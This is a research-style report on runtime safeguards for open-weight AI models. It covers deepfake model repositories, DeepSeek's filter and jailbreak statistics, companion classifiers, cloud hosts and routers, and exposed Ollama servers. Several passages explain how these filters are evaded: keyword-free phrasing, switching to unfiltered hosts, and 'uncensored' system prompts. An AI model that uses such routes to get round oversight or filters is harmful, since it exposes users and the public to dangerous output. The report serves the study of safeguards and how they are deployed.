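Hawkins and colleagues studied what people had built on open image models by the end of 2024. They collected the public records of all 34,439 models that uploaders had tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, a repository popular with makers of image models. These models had been downloaded 14.9 million times since November 2022. An initial check showed that almost all of them were meant to produce photorealistic pictures of an identifiable person.

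Four fifths were LoRA adapters, small files that a user loads on top of a base model to teach it one subject. Making one can take as few as 20 photographs and about 15 minutes on consumer hardware, so the people depicted were not all famous. One had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

The researchers did not generate any pictures, for ethical reasons, so they inferred each model's purpose from its name, tags and description. About 14.5% of the "Celebrity" models were also tagged "sexy". This probably understates how many people used them for sexual images, because Civitai's rules gave uploaders a reason to be discreet. The researchers also hand-labelled a separate set of 15,349 variants of Stable Diffusion and Flux, a newer open model from Black Forest Labs, and found about 2,000 deepfake models, 96% of which depicted women.

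The missing checker does not explain all of this growth. It screened for nudity, not identity, so even if every interface had kept it on, it would have blocked many sexual deepfakes, which do the most obvious harm, but allowed a clothed deepfake of anyone. Uploads also jumped in August 2024, when Black Forest Labs released Flux, and by December 44% of the new Flux adapters on Civitai depicted real people. Better base models and cheaper fine-tuning probably explain more of the growth than the choices of any one interface developer.

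The counts are also a limited measure of harm. A download may lead to no pictures or to thousands, and someone who downloaded ten models counts ten times. The study also did not cover models that people shared privately.

Repositories had more influence over this traffic than the developers of the base models did. The hand-labelled set contained 1,884 deepfake models on Civitai and 197 on Hugging Face. Hugging Face's policy prohibited content depicting people without their consent. Civitai's policy prohibited sexual or suggestive pictures of real people on its site, but did not clearly prohibit models that could make them. Active enforcement seems to have worked where Civitai used it. Civitai reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimised for child abuse material, and Hawkins and colleagues found no models designed to make photorealistic pictures of minors. They also point out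 that a few people upload a large share of deepfake models, including one user who had uploaded 975. Banning the most active accounts could therefore slow the supply.

Payment companies also had influence, because Civitai sells a site currency called Buzz. Money does not seem to have motivated most of the uploaders, since tips for all the deepfake models totaled only about $1,500. But the site itself depended on card payments, and in May 2025, under pressure from payment companies, it banned models that depict real people. The figures from Hawkins and colleagues predate the ban.

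According to Hawkins and colleagues, Britain's Online Safety Act prohibited sharing deepfakes, and critics objected that it left people free to make them. The government then signalled that it would criminalise creating sexually explicit deepfakes. In February 2025 it also introduced a bill that would make it an offence to make, possess or supply an image generator designed to produce child abuse material. The offence would apply to the model file itself, so prosecutors would not have to show that anyone had used it to make a picture.

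### DeepSeek's risk control system

DeepSeek filters R1 on its official service but never included that filter in the download. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, September 2025) describes the filter and reports how the model behaves without it.

After each round of conversation, the software compares the user's question with a list of keywords that often appear in risky requests. Only if a keyword matches does it put the question and R1's answer into a long review prompt and send it to DeepSeek-V3, the company's general-purpose model. V3 analyses the answer and lists the numbers of any safety standards the answer violates, or returns −1 if it violates none. The software then decides whether to retract the exchange.

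This design saves money because V3 reviews only the exchanges that match the keywords. As a result, V3 never reviews a harmful request phrased without any of the listed words.

The review prompt contains 11 standards. One requires V3 to watch for attempts to manipulate the model and to treat unsafe content as a violation even if the answer includes a disclaimer. Others cover violence, weapons, hacking, self-harm and private data, as well as ordinary product problems such as promising to send an email when the assistant can't send one. Some reflect where the company operates, requiring that answers comply with local policies and laws, not teach people to bypass network restrictions, and not "glorify counter-mainstream culture". A deployer in another country would probably want to rewrite some of these, and Guo and colleagues note that developers can customise the standards.

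### Safety with and without the filter

For their main test, the researchers wrote 20 questions in Chinese for each of 28 kinds of risk and translated them into English, for a total of 1,120. They then combined questions from this set with 2,232 jailbreak templates. GPT-4o classified each answer as unsafe, safe or a refusal, and in a sample its labels matched human labels more than 95% of the time. The table shows percentages of all answers.

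| Model | Unsafe, direct question | Refused, direct question | Unsafe, jailbreak | Refused, jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 without filter | 25.2 | 5.6 | 85.9 | 1.9 |
| R1 with filter | 8.5 | 27.3 | 4.3 | 87.3 |
| V3 without filter | 17.6 | 8.1 | 36.4 | 8.9 |
| V3 with filter | 5.3 | 25.4 | 2.3 | 46.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7 | 3.6 | 26.2 | 21.9 |
| OpenAI o1 | 9.0 | 50.4 | 12.1 | 79.8 |

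The filter reduced R1's unsafe answers to direct questions by about two thirds and its unsafe answers to jailbreaks by 95%. R1 with the filter did better on jailbreaks than on direct questions. This may be because jailbreak prompts are more likely to contain a listed keyword or look manipulative to the reviewer.

The improvement came from refusals. On direct questions, the share of answers that were both safe and useful fell from 69.2% to 64.2%, so the filter must have withheld some acceptable answers along with the unsafe ones. All the test questions touched on risky subjects, so the 27.3% refusal rate is a poor guide to how often an ordinary customer would be refused.

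Results in 50 languages show a similar effect. R1 scored 74.2% without the filter and 85.9% with it, close to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 88.3%. However, a safe answer earned five points, a refusal four and an unsafe answer none, so a program that refused every question would have scored 80%, more than R1 without its filter.

On six public safety benchmarks, the filter raised R1's average from 85.9% to 95.0%. The whole difference came from HarmBench, where the score rose from 35.0% to 89.3%. Guo and colleagues attribute the low unfiltered score mainly to copyright questions, such as requests for song lyrics, which R1 answered. The jailbreak test is therefore better evidence of how the filter handles dangerous requests. However, DeepSeek designed both that test and the filter, and a filter may do better on a test based on its own developer's idea of risk.

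On HarmBench, R1's score without the filter rose from 35.0% to 58.0% when the evaluation counted only the final answer, not the written reasoning. A deployer that shows customers the full reasoning may therefore expose them to harmful text that the answer omits.

Guo and colleagues conclude that R1 alone has a moderate level of safety, comparable to that of GPT-4o from May 2024. The comparison is fair for direct questions, where GPT-4o's unsafe rate was 22.0%, but not for jailbreaks, where the unsafe rate was 30.4% for GPT-4o and 85.9% for unfiltered R1. They attribute open models' weakness under jailbreaks to the lack of a risk control system in local deployments. This can only partly explain R1's results, because V3, built on the same base model, had an unsafe rate of 36.4% without any filter. R1's own refusals were unusually easy to get around, so it depended on the filter more than V3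 did.

DeepSeek recommends that developers who offer services based on R1 add a comparable risk control system, and it gives the same advice for open models in general. The paper includes the full review prompt but describes the keyword list only in general terms, so a deployer has to compile its own list in every language its customers use. The deployer also needs a model to act as the reviewer. V3, which DeepSeek uses, has 671 billion parameters, which is a lot to run just for reviewing. A smaller reviewer would need less compute, but the published results do not show how well one would work.

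How users are affected depends on how many deployers follow this advice. If half of all jailbreak attempts on R1 went to services with DeepSeek's filter and half to copies without a filter, about 45% would still produce an unsafe answer.

### Classifiers for others to run

A developer can also publish a filter for other people to use. Meta has done this since December 2023 with Llama Guard, a series of language models trained to label a prompt or an answer safe or unsafe and to identify the category of any violation. The latest versions also check images and handle several languages, according to a survey of safety tools by Spisak, Greco and colleagues for the AI Alliance, an association of companies and research institutions.

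Because Meta trained a set of harm categories into Llama Guard, a deployer can start using it without writing a policy. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025 in versions with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters, works more like DeepSeek's reviewer. The deployer writes a policy, and the model reads it together with the text, reasons about whether the text complies, and gives a verdict. A gaming forum could use it to find posts about cheating and later change the rules without retraining the model.

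OpenAI warns that this flexible approach can be less accurate than a classifier trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples, and that reasoning about every message takes time and computing power. For its own services, OpenAI uses smaller, faster classifiers to choose which content gets a full review. DeepSeek's keyword list also makes this choice, but more crudely.

Llama Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard only produce verdicts. The deployer has to write the code that sends them each prompt and answer, decide what happens when they flag something, and pay for the extra computation. It also has to decide whether to hold each answer until the check is finished, which makes the product feel slower, or show it immediately and withdraw it if it is flagged. Meta tells developers to deploy its Llama models only as part of a system with additional safeguards. For Prompt Guard, a smaller Meta classifier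 that detects attacks on a model, Spisak and colleagues recommend further training on data from the deployer's application.

A classifier of this kind reads only text or images, so it can work with almost any model and is much easier to reuse than a set of steering vectors and thresholds. A host could put the same copy of Llama Guard in front of twenty different models, including derivatives whose makers never considered safety.

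Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) include releasing a safety classifier alongside a model's weights among their examples of good practice in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint project of Zhipu and the Chinese AI safety organisation Concordia AI. Like AISI, they consider such a classifier useful even though anyone with the weights can switch it off. They also want developers to disclose whether safety monitoring covers a model's full reasoning or only its final output, which a deployer would need to know given R1's HarmBench scores.

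### Evidence on adoption

It is much harder to establish how many deployers run these classifiers than how well the classifiers work. The survey by Spisak and colleagues on safety work in 2024 drew 110 responses from AI Alliance member organisations. Respondents rated the importance of safety for their applications at about 8 out of 10 on average, and gave legal requirements as their main motive, followed by regulation and customer satisfaction. Some used Granite Guardian, IBM's equivalent of Llama Guard, and others had built their own tools. Better guardrails were among their most common requests, after better safety evaluations and automated attack testing, so many were evidently not satisfied with what was available.

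These answers come from an unusually favourable group. Meta and IBM, which both publish safety classifiers, led the Alliance's work on trust and safety, and about half of the respondents came from large companies. Llama and OpenAI's closed GPT models were the most popular models among respondents, so some were describing products in which OpenAI already ran its own safeguards. Hobbyists with downloaded models were unlikely to receive the questionnaire. Respondents who named a tool may have run it on all traffic or only on one pilot project.

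Another possible measure is the ratio of a classifier's downloads to those of the model it is meant to protect, but this ratio would be easy to misread. If Llama Guard had one download for every ten of a Llama chat model, the true share of protected use could be far higher than 10%, because a host can download the classifier once and apply it to millions of requests. The share could also be far lower if most of the downloads came from researchers running benchmarks or from automated tests that fetch the file repeatedly. Some people also use Llama Guard with other companies' models.

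Searching public code for programs that call a classifier measures deployment more directly, but it misses private code, which includes most commercial products. It can also count safeguards that are not running. Before December 2022, for example, a search would have found Stable Diffusion's safety checker in AUTOMATIC's interface, where it was off by default.

The most useful figure would be the share of requests that pass through a working classifier. A host can calculate this share from its own records and could publish it. Self-hosters' records, if they keep any, are on their own machines.

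## Companies that host open models

Companies that host open-weight models could run the same safeguards as the developer of a closed model, but the safeguards they do run vary a lot, even within one company. Microsoft sells open models in three ways through its AI platform, Foundry (formerly Azure AI Foundry), and which safeguards are on depends on which of the three the customer chooses.

### Three ways to buy from Microsoft

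Microsoft sells some models directly to customers, including OpenAI's models and selected models from other developers such as DeepSeek, Meta and Mistral AI. Its price list also includes several versions of Moonshot's Kimi K2. Except for audio models, all the models it sells directly come with a default guardrail, Microsoft's name for a set of classifiers that check prompts and answers and can block them.

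Microsoft's listed default settings for text models in its older portal block hateful, violent, sexual and self-harm content of at least medium severity, in both prompts and answers. They also check prompts for jailbreaks and answers for copyrighted text and code. The violence category includes weapons and terrorism, but no category covers hacking, so a plainly worded request for a working exploit would probably pass.

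Customers can adjust the thresholds, but only customers Microsoft has approved can switch detection off. In the older portal, however, customers can disable the filter for some deployments with a toggle, according to Microsoft's *Guardrails & controls for Models sold by Azure (classic)*.

Customers can also weaken the filter by accident. Microsoft's guide to the thresholds labels "low" the least restrictive setting, but that setting blocks the most, because it flags content of low severity and above. A customer that relied on the label would get a looser filter when it wanted a stricter one, or the reverse. Customers can also make mistakes with agents (AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks). An agent's own guardrail completely replaces the underlying model's, so if a builder leaves out a category, the model's settings don't fill the gap. Microsoft lets administrators require minimum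 guardrails across their organisation's deployments, which can prevent some of these mistakes.

Microsoft also monitors these models for repeated abuse. Its software looks for suspicious patterns and may select a sample of a customer's prompts and answers for review, first by AI models and then, if necessary, by employees. Some customers can get an exemption from storage and human review, but automated checks may continue. Microsoft can restrict an account that shows severe or recurring abuse.

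Microsoft's *Data, privacy, and security for use of models through the model catalog* explains that Microsoft may tell a model's developer which customers use the model and how much, but does not share what they write. DeepSeek could therefore learn from Azure how much its model is used, but not how people misuse it.

Customers can instead choose a model run by Fireworks AI, a specialist host, while Microsoft handles billing and access. MENA Startup Digest's *Microsoft Makes 26 Fireworks AI Models Available to Startups on Azure Foundry* reports that this service was generally available by August 2026. Microsoft applies its default guardrail to these models unless the customer specifies another, but it does not evaluate their safety and makes customers "solely responsible" for deciding whether a model suits their purpose. Customers can also upload their own weights if these derive from certain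 Kimi, GLM, gpt-oss or Qwen models. Fireworks AI promises to retain no data by default and to hold prompts only in temporary memory while processing each request.

The newest option is managed compute, which Microsoft introduced as a preview in June 2026 (*Announcing Foundry Managed Compute*). The customer picks an open model from a large Hugging Face collection and rents dedicated processors by the hour. Microsoft's *Deploy open-source models with managed compute (Preview)* states that the service has no built-in content filtering during the preview, so a customer that wants a filter has to write code that calls Microsoft's content-safety service separately.

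| | Sold by Microsoft | Run by Fireworks | Managed compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter at the start | On | On | None |
| Customer's control | Can adjust it; needs approval to switch it off | Can specify another guardrail | Can add one |
| Records | Samples of suspicious prompts and answers | No prompts by default | Request counts, response times and token counts |
| Microsoft has evaluated the model | Yes | No | No |

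Microsoft has the technical control to add the filter that managed compute lacks. It builds and tests the serving software and updates it on running deployments without customer action. Each deployment starts from a template that fixes the software, processors and maximum text length. Microsoft could add a classifier to this setup, or even activation-level safeguards if it first prepared the directions and thresholds for each model. Before adding a model to the collection, it checks the licence, looks for unsafe code and tests performance, but the process it describes does not include testing how the model handles harmful requests.

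The same model can be available in all three ways. The AI Wire's *Microsoft Foundry Adds DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731 and NVIDIA Nemotron 3.5 Lightning Models* (2026) reports that customers could get the two new models through Azure, Fireworks or Hugging Face. Microsoft advertises that switching between these options is easy because the application's code stays the same and only the deployment name changes. An application builder who changes that name could therefore lose the default filter.

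The marketing does not make this risk obvious. In July, Hugging Face (2026) wrote that its models on managed compute came with the "same enterprise security, governance, observability, and billing" as every other model on Foundry. A reader could easily assume this included the content filter.

### Filters as an option

Other hosts leave the filter off until a customer turns it on. On Databricks, a data and AI platform, the customer creates a policy, selects the unsafe-content guardrail, chooses whether to check prompts, answers or both, and attaches the policy to a model. Amazon's model-hosting service, Bedrock, has a similar feature called Guardrails, which customers configure and attach to their requests.

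Phoeniqs, a smaller host, sells each model in two versions. Its *Access Models with Guardrails* explains that customers add "-GRC" to a model's name to get content safety and sensitive-data filtering, and can choose between the versions for every request. This is much less work than setting up a policy, but application builders still have to know that the guarded version exists. Anyone who copies the ordinary model name from an example gets the unguarded one.

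Whether a host turns a filter on by default can matter more than how good the filter is. Suppose a hypothetical filter catches 90% of harmful requests wherever it runs. If the host offers it as an option and customers with 20% of the traffic turn it on, it stops 18% of harmful requests. If the host turns it on for everyone and customers with 10% of the traffic have it removed, it stops 81%. These figures apply to ordinary use, not to someone who picks a host to avoid filters.

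### Routers

Many application builders leave the choice of host to a router, a service that passes each request for a model to one of the companies that run that model. OpenRouter is a popular example, and Hugging Face offers another. Hugging Face's *Inference Providers* lists 18 partners, including Fireworks, Together and Groq.

When a builder requests a model such as gpt-oss-120b through Hugging Face's router, the router by default picks the host that produces the most tokens (words or parts of words) per second. If the builder adds ":cheapest" to the model's name, the router picks the host with the lowest price per output token. Adding ":preferred" makes it follow an order the builder has set, and ":groq" sends the request to Groq. If the router chose the host and that host becomes unavailable, the router automatically sends requests to another.

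None of these rules depends on a host's safeguards. Suppose a homework app uses the default setting. On Monday the fastest host happens to run a classifier, which blocks a question about making a weapon when the builder tests the app. On Tuesday that host goes down, and the router switches to one without a classifier. The model's name stays the same and the app keeps working, so the builder has no reason to notice. The model should still have its trained-in refusals, but hosts can compress the same model by different amounts, so those may change somewhat too.

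This also complicates safety testing. If a researcher tests a model through a router without restricting it to one host, the results may mix filtered and unfiltered answers. If the router uses one host for the baseline and another for the experiment, a change in refusal rates may be due entirely to the change of host.

Naming a host avoids most of this uncertainty, although the host can still change its own settings. Being able to choose a host also makes misuse easier, because one Hugging Face account works with all 18 partners. Someone looking for the least protected host can send the same request to each and stay with whichever answers. Without the router, they would need an account with each company.

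A router could also run a safeguard itself. Hugging Face routes requests to the hosts through its own servers, so a single classifier there could cover all the traffic. Customers who disliked the classifier could go directly to a host, though switching would take some effort.

### How much use passes through hosts

Nobody can calculate the hosts' exact share of open-weight use because self-hosters don't report how much they run, but figures from individual hosts give a sense of scale. When Microsoft announced its Fireworks partnership in March 2026, Fireworks was processing over 13 trillion tokens a day and about 180,000 requests a second, according to a summary on daily.dev, a site for programmers.

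That is about 15.6 billion requests a day, averaging a little over 800 tokens each. A heavy user of a model on a home computer might send a hundred requests a day, and about 155 million such people would be needed to match Fireworks. Hobbyists therefore probably account for a small part of total use. It is harder to rule out a large share for companies that run models on their own servers, since one automated system can send millions of requests a day.

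The share of a model's use that goes through hosts probably also depends on the model's size. Kimi K3 is a 1.56-terabyte download, according to Willison (2026) in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*. An H100, a processor commonly used for AI, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone would fill 20 of them. At Microsoft's managed-compute rate of $7.91 an hour for each H100, 20 would cost about $158 an hour, or nearly $1.4 million a year. Most people who want to use K3 will pay a host for each request instead. Hosts may handle much less of the use of a small model that runs on a laptop.

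The evidence on concentration is weaker. Hugging Face's 18 partners do not all run the same models, and some, such as Fal AI, are listed for images, video and speech but not for chat. Willison found seven hosts offering K3 on OpenRouter on the day Moonshot released the weights. These counts show that customers had a choice of hosts, but one of the seven could have handled nearly all the traffic. Measuring concentration would require each host's volume for the same model over the same period, including traffic that bypasses routers.

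Token counts are also a poor measure of exposure to harm. A coding agent can use millions of tokens in an afternoon, while a question about suicide methods needs only a few dozen, so a host could process most of the tokens but few of the conversations in which a safeguard matters. Fireworks' total does not show how many people used its service, which models they used, or how many of their requests went through a filter.

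### Kimi K3 before and after release

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. Interconnected, a newsletter on technology and China, points out that the model was available only on Moonshot's platform between those dates. For those eleven days, Moonshot controlled all of K3's runtime safeguards.

Open weights therefore cannot explain why K3's safeguards failed to stop offensive cyber work in the tests that UK AISI and CAISI published on 23 July.

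The testers used two kinds of task. One, ExploitBench, contains 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and measures how far a model gets toward turning each one into a working attack. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. K3 never reached arbitrary code execution, the most serious outcome, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. The most capable models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 vulnerabilities.

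The other task was The Last Ones, the 32-step attack on a simulated company network. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack a small, poorly defended company network on its own if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. Real networks may be harder to attack, since the simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

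A monitor would have had a lot of evidence, because each attempt on the network could use up to 100 million tokens, far more than a single ambiguous question about a security tool. But someone hired to test a company's defences would produce similar traffic. To block attacks without blocking these customers, a host may need to verify who they are and what they have permission to test, which a classifier alone can't do.

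The evaluation shows that Moonshot's control of the service was not enough to stop the testers' requests, but not why. UK AISI and CAISI did not describe the safeguards on Moonshot's service, so K3 may have had no filter for cyber misuse or one that didn't work. The testers also switched off the American models' system-level safeguards, so the result doesn't show that American services were safer.

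After 27 July, other hosts could offer K3 with better safeguards than Moonshot's, or with none. Hosts that wanted better safeguards would have had to choose them carefully. For example, the standard categories in Microsoft's filter would not have addressed the weakness the testers found, even with the filter on.

Moonshot AI kept some influence over these hosts through K3's licence. A company that sells access to the model needs a separate agreement if it and its affiliates have more than $20 million in revenue over any 12 months. Services that only relay requests to other hosts, such as routers, are exempt. Interconnected calls the $20 million threshold "comically low" and notes that almost all cloud platforms that resell models exceed it.

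Moonshot could use these agreements to require a classifier or abuse monitoring. The public licence sets no safety requirements for hosts, though it requires users to comply with the law and very large commercial products to display the name "Kimi K3". Safety requirements in the agreements would do little about people who run K3 privately, because the licence does not require an agreement for internal use.

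### Why hosts hold back

Hosts that run the same model compete largely on price and speed. On K3's release day, most of the seven hosts on OpenRouter charged the same as Moonshot, $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. A classifier adds to a host's costs, and the customer may see no improvement in the answers. Suppose a host spends $12 to produce output that it sells for $15. If safeguards add 10% to its costs, its $3 margin falls by $1.20, or 40%. If the host raises its price, a router set to ":cheapest" will send the traffic elsewhere.

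Customers have a similar reason to switch filters off. In Microsoft's older portal, they may have to pay separately for filtering, and when the filter blocks something, they pay for both the check and the model call. A false alarm therefore costs them money and leaves them without an answer.

Filters can also make a service slower. Microsoft's older filter runs synchronously, checking the text as part of processing the request. How much this hurts a host depends on how customers measure speed. Hugging Face ranks hosts by tokens per second, so a short check before the answer begins might not affect a host's position, although users would still wait longer for the first word. A check that runs while the model writes the answer could lower the host's ranking if it slowed the output.

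Privacy promises limit monitoring more than filtering. A host that deletes every prompt after answering can still run a classifier while the prompt is in memory, and Microsoft's default guardrail on Fireworks models shows that customers can have both privacy and filtering. But the host can't later search a month of conversations for patterns that no single request revealed. It could keep a count of each account's flagged requests without keeping the text, which would catch some repeated abuse. Some customers might object even to that, such as a law firm or hospital that chose the host for its privacy promise.

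Other customers want the model without a filter. Phoeniqs recommends its standard version for research, evaluation and internal tools, where people want to see "raw model behaviour". A company that studies malware also has reason to ask for an unfiltered model. Hosts can require approval for these requests, as Microsoft does, but reviewing applications takes staff, and a small host may find it easier to leave filtering to all its customers.

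Microsoft's terms for Fireworks models leave the safety assessment to the customer, who may be a two-person startup with less expertise and money than either company. But the startup knows its users better, and a filter suitable for a children's app would be a nuisance in a crime writer's tool. That is a good reason to let customers adjust the settings, but a weaker reason to provide no filter by default, because the host can supply a basic one at much lower cost than each startup could.

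### Why some filter anyway

One reason hosts add safety controls is demand from business customers. Phoeniqs says it built its guarded versions because teams increasingly need to show that safety controls run on every request in production, not just that a policy document requires them. A bank's compliance department may insist on such evidence, and a host that can provide it can compete on more than price. This matters less to hosts whose customers are mostly hobbyists and small developers.

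Regulation also gives hosts a reason to apply safeguards. Microsoft requires all customers of its AI services to follow a code of conduct, which it redesigned to fit emerging rules such as the EU's AI Act. A code of conduct gives the host grounds to act against a customer, and abuse monitoring helps the host find violations, but a code alone doesn't stop a harmful answer. Some proposals would go further by placing direct duties on hosts.

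Large hosts can also spread the cost of safety classifiers. Microsoft can use the same ones across many models and customers, while a new host with three models has to pay for a similar system out of much less revenue. A big company with many other products also has more to lose from a scandal. These differences may explain why Microsoft turns on a filter by default for the models it sells directly and those that Fireworks runs. Customers who want to avoid safeguards can still use smaller services that sell access to uncensored models.

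## Self-managed models and the uptake of updates

A host can fix a weakness in a model once for all its customers, but each self-hoster has to hear about the fix, download it, check that it doesn't break anything and restart the model.

Researchers can only partly measure how often this happens, by scanning the internet for models that respond to requests from anyone and by reading the public code of software projects that load open-weight models.

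### Ollama servers open to the internet

Ollama normally accepts requests only from the computer it runs on. An operator can change one setting to reach it from elsewhere, but then anyone on the internet can use the model without a password unless a firewall blocks the connection. Some operators probably expose their models without realising it. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Ollama in the Wild* that the standard recipe for running Ollama in Docker, a tool for packaging software, opens it to other machines by default.

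The security company SentinelOne and Censys, which scans the internet, looked for these servers over 293 days. SentinelOne's *Silent Brothers*, published in January 2026, reports 7.23 million observations of 175,108 servers in 130 countries. Most were short-lived, and 36% appeared only once. About 23,000 persistent servers, 13% of the total, accounted for 76% of the observations.

The servers were spread over thousands of networks but ran much the same models. Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2 were the most common families, in that order, however the researchers counted. The most common size was 8 to 14 billion parameters, and 72% of the compression formats stored each weight in about four bits. These models fit on a good home computer and are far smaller than Kimi K3, so the scan is better evidence about everyday misuse, such as spam and phishing, than about advanced hacking.

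Just over 48% of the servers advertised tool calling, which lets a model run code, query a database or contact another service through the surrounding software. SentinelOne considers this the most serious risk, because a stranger who can prompt such a model may be able to make it act on the operator's systems. The figure probably overstates how many servers were exposed in this way, because it shows only that their models support tool calls, not that the operators had connected any tools.

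The researchers could also read some system prompts, the standing instructions that an operator places before a conversation. According to LexisNexis' reprint of the Reuters report, *Open-source AI models vulnerable to criminal misuse, researchers warn*, prompts were visible for about a quarter of the models, and the researchers judged that 7.5% of those prompts could enable harmful activity. That is roughly 2% of all the models they observed.

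At least 201 servers, about 0.1% of the total, used a standard "uncensored" prompt that told the model to drop its safety rules. Carrier Management (2026), which also carried the Reuters story, describes hundreds of such cases. The true number may be higher because most prompts were hidden, but even ten times as many would be only about 1% of servers. Operators can also get fewer refusals by running an uncensored model, which needs no special prompt.

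Neither number measures how many operators had added a safeguard. Someone who contacts Ollama directly bypasses any classifier running in front of it and can't see that the classifier exists. The lists of installed models could give a rough estimate, because Ollama users can install Llama Guard like any other model. It would be useful to count the servers that have it in the next scan.

### Why these servers are a poor sample

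A scan like this misses models that aren't exposed to the internet, such as one behind a hospital's firewall or one that a student runs in Ollama on a laptop with the default settings. It finds only servers whose operators opened them to the internet, often by mistake, so these servers probably get less maintenance than self-hosted models in general. But the scan may underrepresent deliberate misuse, since someone with criminal plans has good reason to keep a server private.

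The scan also covers only one program. *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (Hou, Han and colleagues, 2025) reports 320,102 public services across 15 serving frameworks. Companies that serve many users are more likely to choose vLLM than Ollama and may well maintain it better.

Even the count of exposed Ollama servers depends heavily on the method. An earlier count, Censys' *Ollama Drama*, found about 10,600, more than a quarter of them not on Ollama's usual port (the numbered channel on which a program listens). ThaiCERT's *Critical Vulnerability in Ollama May Expose Over 300,000 Publicly Accessible Instances* gives the much higher figure in its title.

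Much of the difference probably comes from counting over time. Xu and colleagues scanned the usual port every day for a year and found 152,137 internet addresses in total, but only about 13,250 on an average day. The median address was active for five days. A home connection whose address changes every week can add dozens of entries to the total, so the figure of 175,000 servers may overstate the number of operators.

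Where a server is hosted affects how easily its operator can be warned. SentinelOne places 56% of the servers on the networks of telecom companies, including home internet providers, and could not classify the network type for 19%. But servers that stay online longer seem more likely to be hosted in the cloud. When Xu and colleagues weighted each address by the number of days it was active, ten cloud and hosting companies accounted for 47% of the total. Those companies could notify their customers, who are much easier to reach than people running servers at home. They could also block Ollama's port unless a customer asks for it to be open.

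### Four routes for a safety fix

Suppose a developer discovers that a simple trick makes its open-weight model give detailed instructions for self-harm. The developer could respond in four ways, each of which requires different people to act.

| Fix | Who has to act | Copies that stay behind |
|---|---|---|
| New weights | Everyone who runs the model, and everyone who has made a derivative of it | Old downloads, and derivatives that nobody maintains |
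| New companion classifier | Every deployer | Deployments with no classifier or an outdated one |
| New prompt template | People who repackage the model, then deployers | Old packages, and apps that use their own template |
| New serving software | The operator of each machine | Machines that nobody maintains, and machines that run other software |

New weights can correct the model's own behaviour without any extra program, but they are the hardest fix to pass on. Most exposed Ollama servers use compressed models, so someone has to compress the corrected weights for those machines. The maker of a derivative, such as the legal Italian model mentioned earlier, has to repeat the fine-tuning on the new weights and test the result. If the maker has lost interest, the derivative's users keep the old flaw, even if they install every update they are offered.

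A new classifier avoids this problem because it also works with derivative models. However, an update to Llama Guard reaches only deployers who already use it, and they are probably the more careful ones.

A prompt template arranges the system prompt and the user's messages in the format that the model learned during training. The developer can add safety instructions to the template, and because the file is tiny, this is the easiest fix to distribute. However, files made for home use often contain a copy of the template alongside the weights, so a correction on the developer's page doesn't change them. Many apps also replace the default system prompt with their own, usually for harmless reasons such as naming the assistant, and this removes any safety instructions it contained.

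An update to the serving software covers every model on a machine, including derivatives. This makes it an attractive way to distribute safeguards, since the average exposed server in SentinelOne's scan had three or four models. But so far, the well-documented updates protect the machine from attackers and do not change how a model answers harmful requests.

### How often software projects change models

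Application builders who load a model in their own code decide when to replace it. In *When AI Models Become Dependencies*, Banyongrakkul, Zahedi and colleagues (2026) measured how often builders replace their models. They searched GitHub, the main site for sharing code, for commands that load models from Hugging Face. From about 240,000 candidates, they selected 323 established projects that were written in Python and had regular releases. These projects had 4,988 releases in total.

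For each release, they listed the models that the code loaded and how many times each appeared. They compared consecutive releases, starting when a project first used a model. They counted an addition when a model appeared more often than in the previous release, and a removal when it appeared less often. They counted a replacement, which they call a migration, only when an addition and a removal occurred in the same file and the same edit, and the code or its notes contained evidence that the developer meant to swap one model for the other.

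For example, suppose version 1.1 of a project loads model A in two places and model C in one, and version 1.2 loads A, D and E once each. A and C each lose one appearance, and D and E each gain one. If the developer wrote in a note that E replaces A, this counts as one migration (A to E), one addition (D) and one removal (C).

Models changed in 406 of 2,814 release transitions (14.4%), while ordinary software libraries changed in 38.1% of the same transitions. Of the 1,426 model changes, 89% were additions, 8% removals and 3% migrations. Migrations occurred in only 25 transitions, less than 1% of the total.

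Apps therefore often add a safer model but keep the old one. Among release lines whose number of models grew, 41% had only additions, and the median line ended with twice as many models as it started with. If an app adds a corrected model for new features but still uses the old one for a two-year-old feature, its users remain exposed when they use that older feature.

Developers' stated reasons for changing models are also discouraging for anyone hoping to spread a safety fix. Among changes with a recorded reason, 37% added new functions and 33% dealt with gaps in testing, often by adding a second model to check the first. Others made the software faster or responded to changes in a model's licence or supporting code. None of the 20 narrower categories of reasons concerns harmful output. Developers explained only 23% of model changes, though, so others could have had unrecorded safety reasons.

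These results are only indirect evidence about chatbots. The most frequently added model was BERT, an older language model that classifies and analyses text but doesn't hold conversations, so projects that use it have no refusal behaviour to update. The method also misses models that users choose in a settings file or when they start the program, which is common in chat software. On the other hand, the projects were more active than most, so a typical hobby project may change its models even less often. When a project switches to a safer model, people who run the old release still have to upgrade.

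### Pinned versions and unclear names

Hugging Face keeps past versions of each model's files, so a programmer can pin a model by naming the exact version to load. Otherwise, the program fetches whichever version is current. *Software Dependencies 2.0* (Yasmin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) found that only 47 of 401 projects (12%) pinned a model.

If a developer released a safety fix by replacing the weights under the same name, the other 88% of projects would get it the next time they fetched the model. But developers often publish an improved model under a new name, and a program that asks for GLM-5.2 will never receive GLM-5.3, whether or not it pins a version.

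Automatic replacement also carries a risk. If someone took over a developer's account and swapped in a harmful model, unpinned programs would load it. This danger is realistic enough to plan for. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an intruder gaining access to part of the company's production systems in July, although the company found no sign of tampering with public models. Datadog's *State of DevSecOps* describes the same trade-off in ordinary software, where pinning protects against malicious releases but libraries still need to stay current. A deployer can get protection and stay current by pinning a version and regularly checking for a better one, but this takes continued attention.

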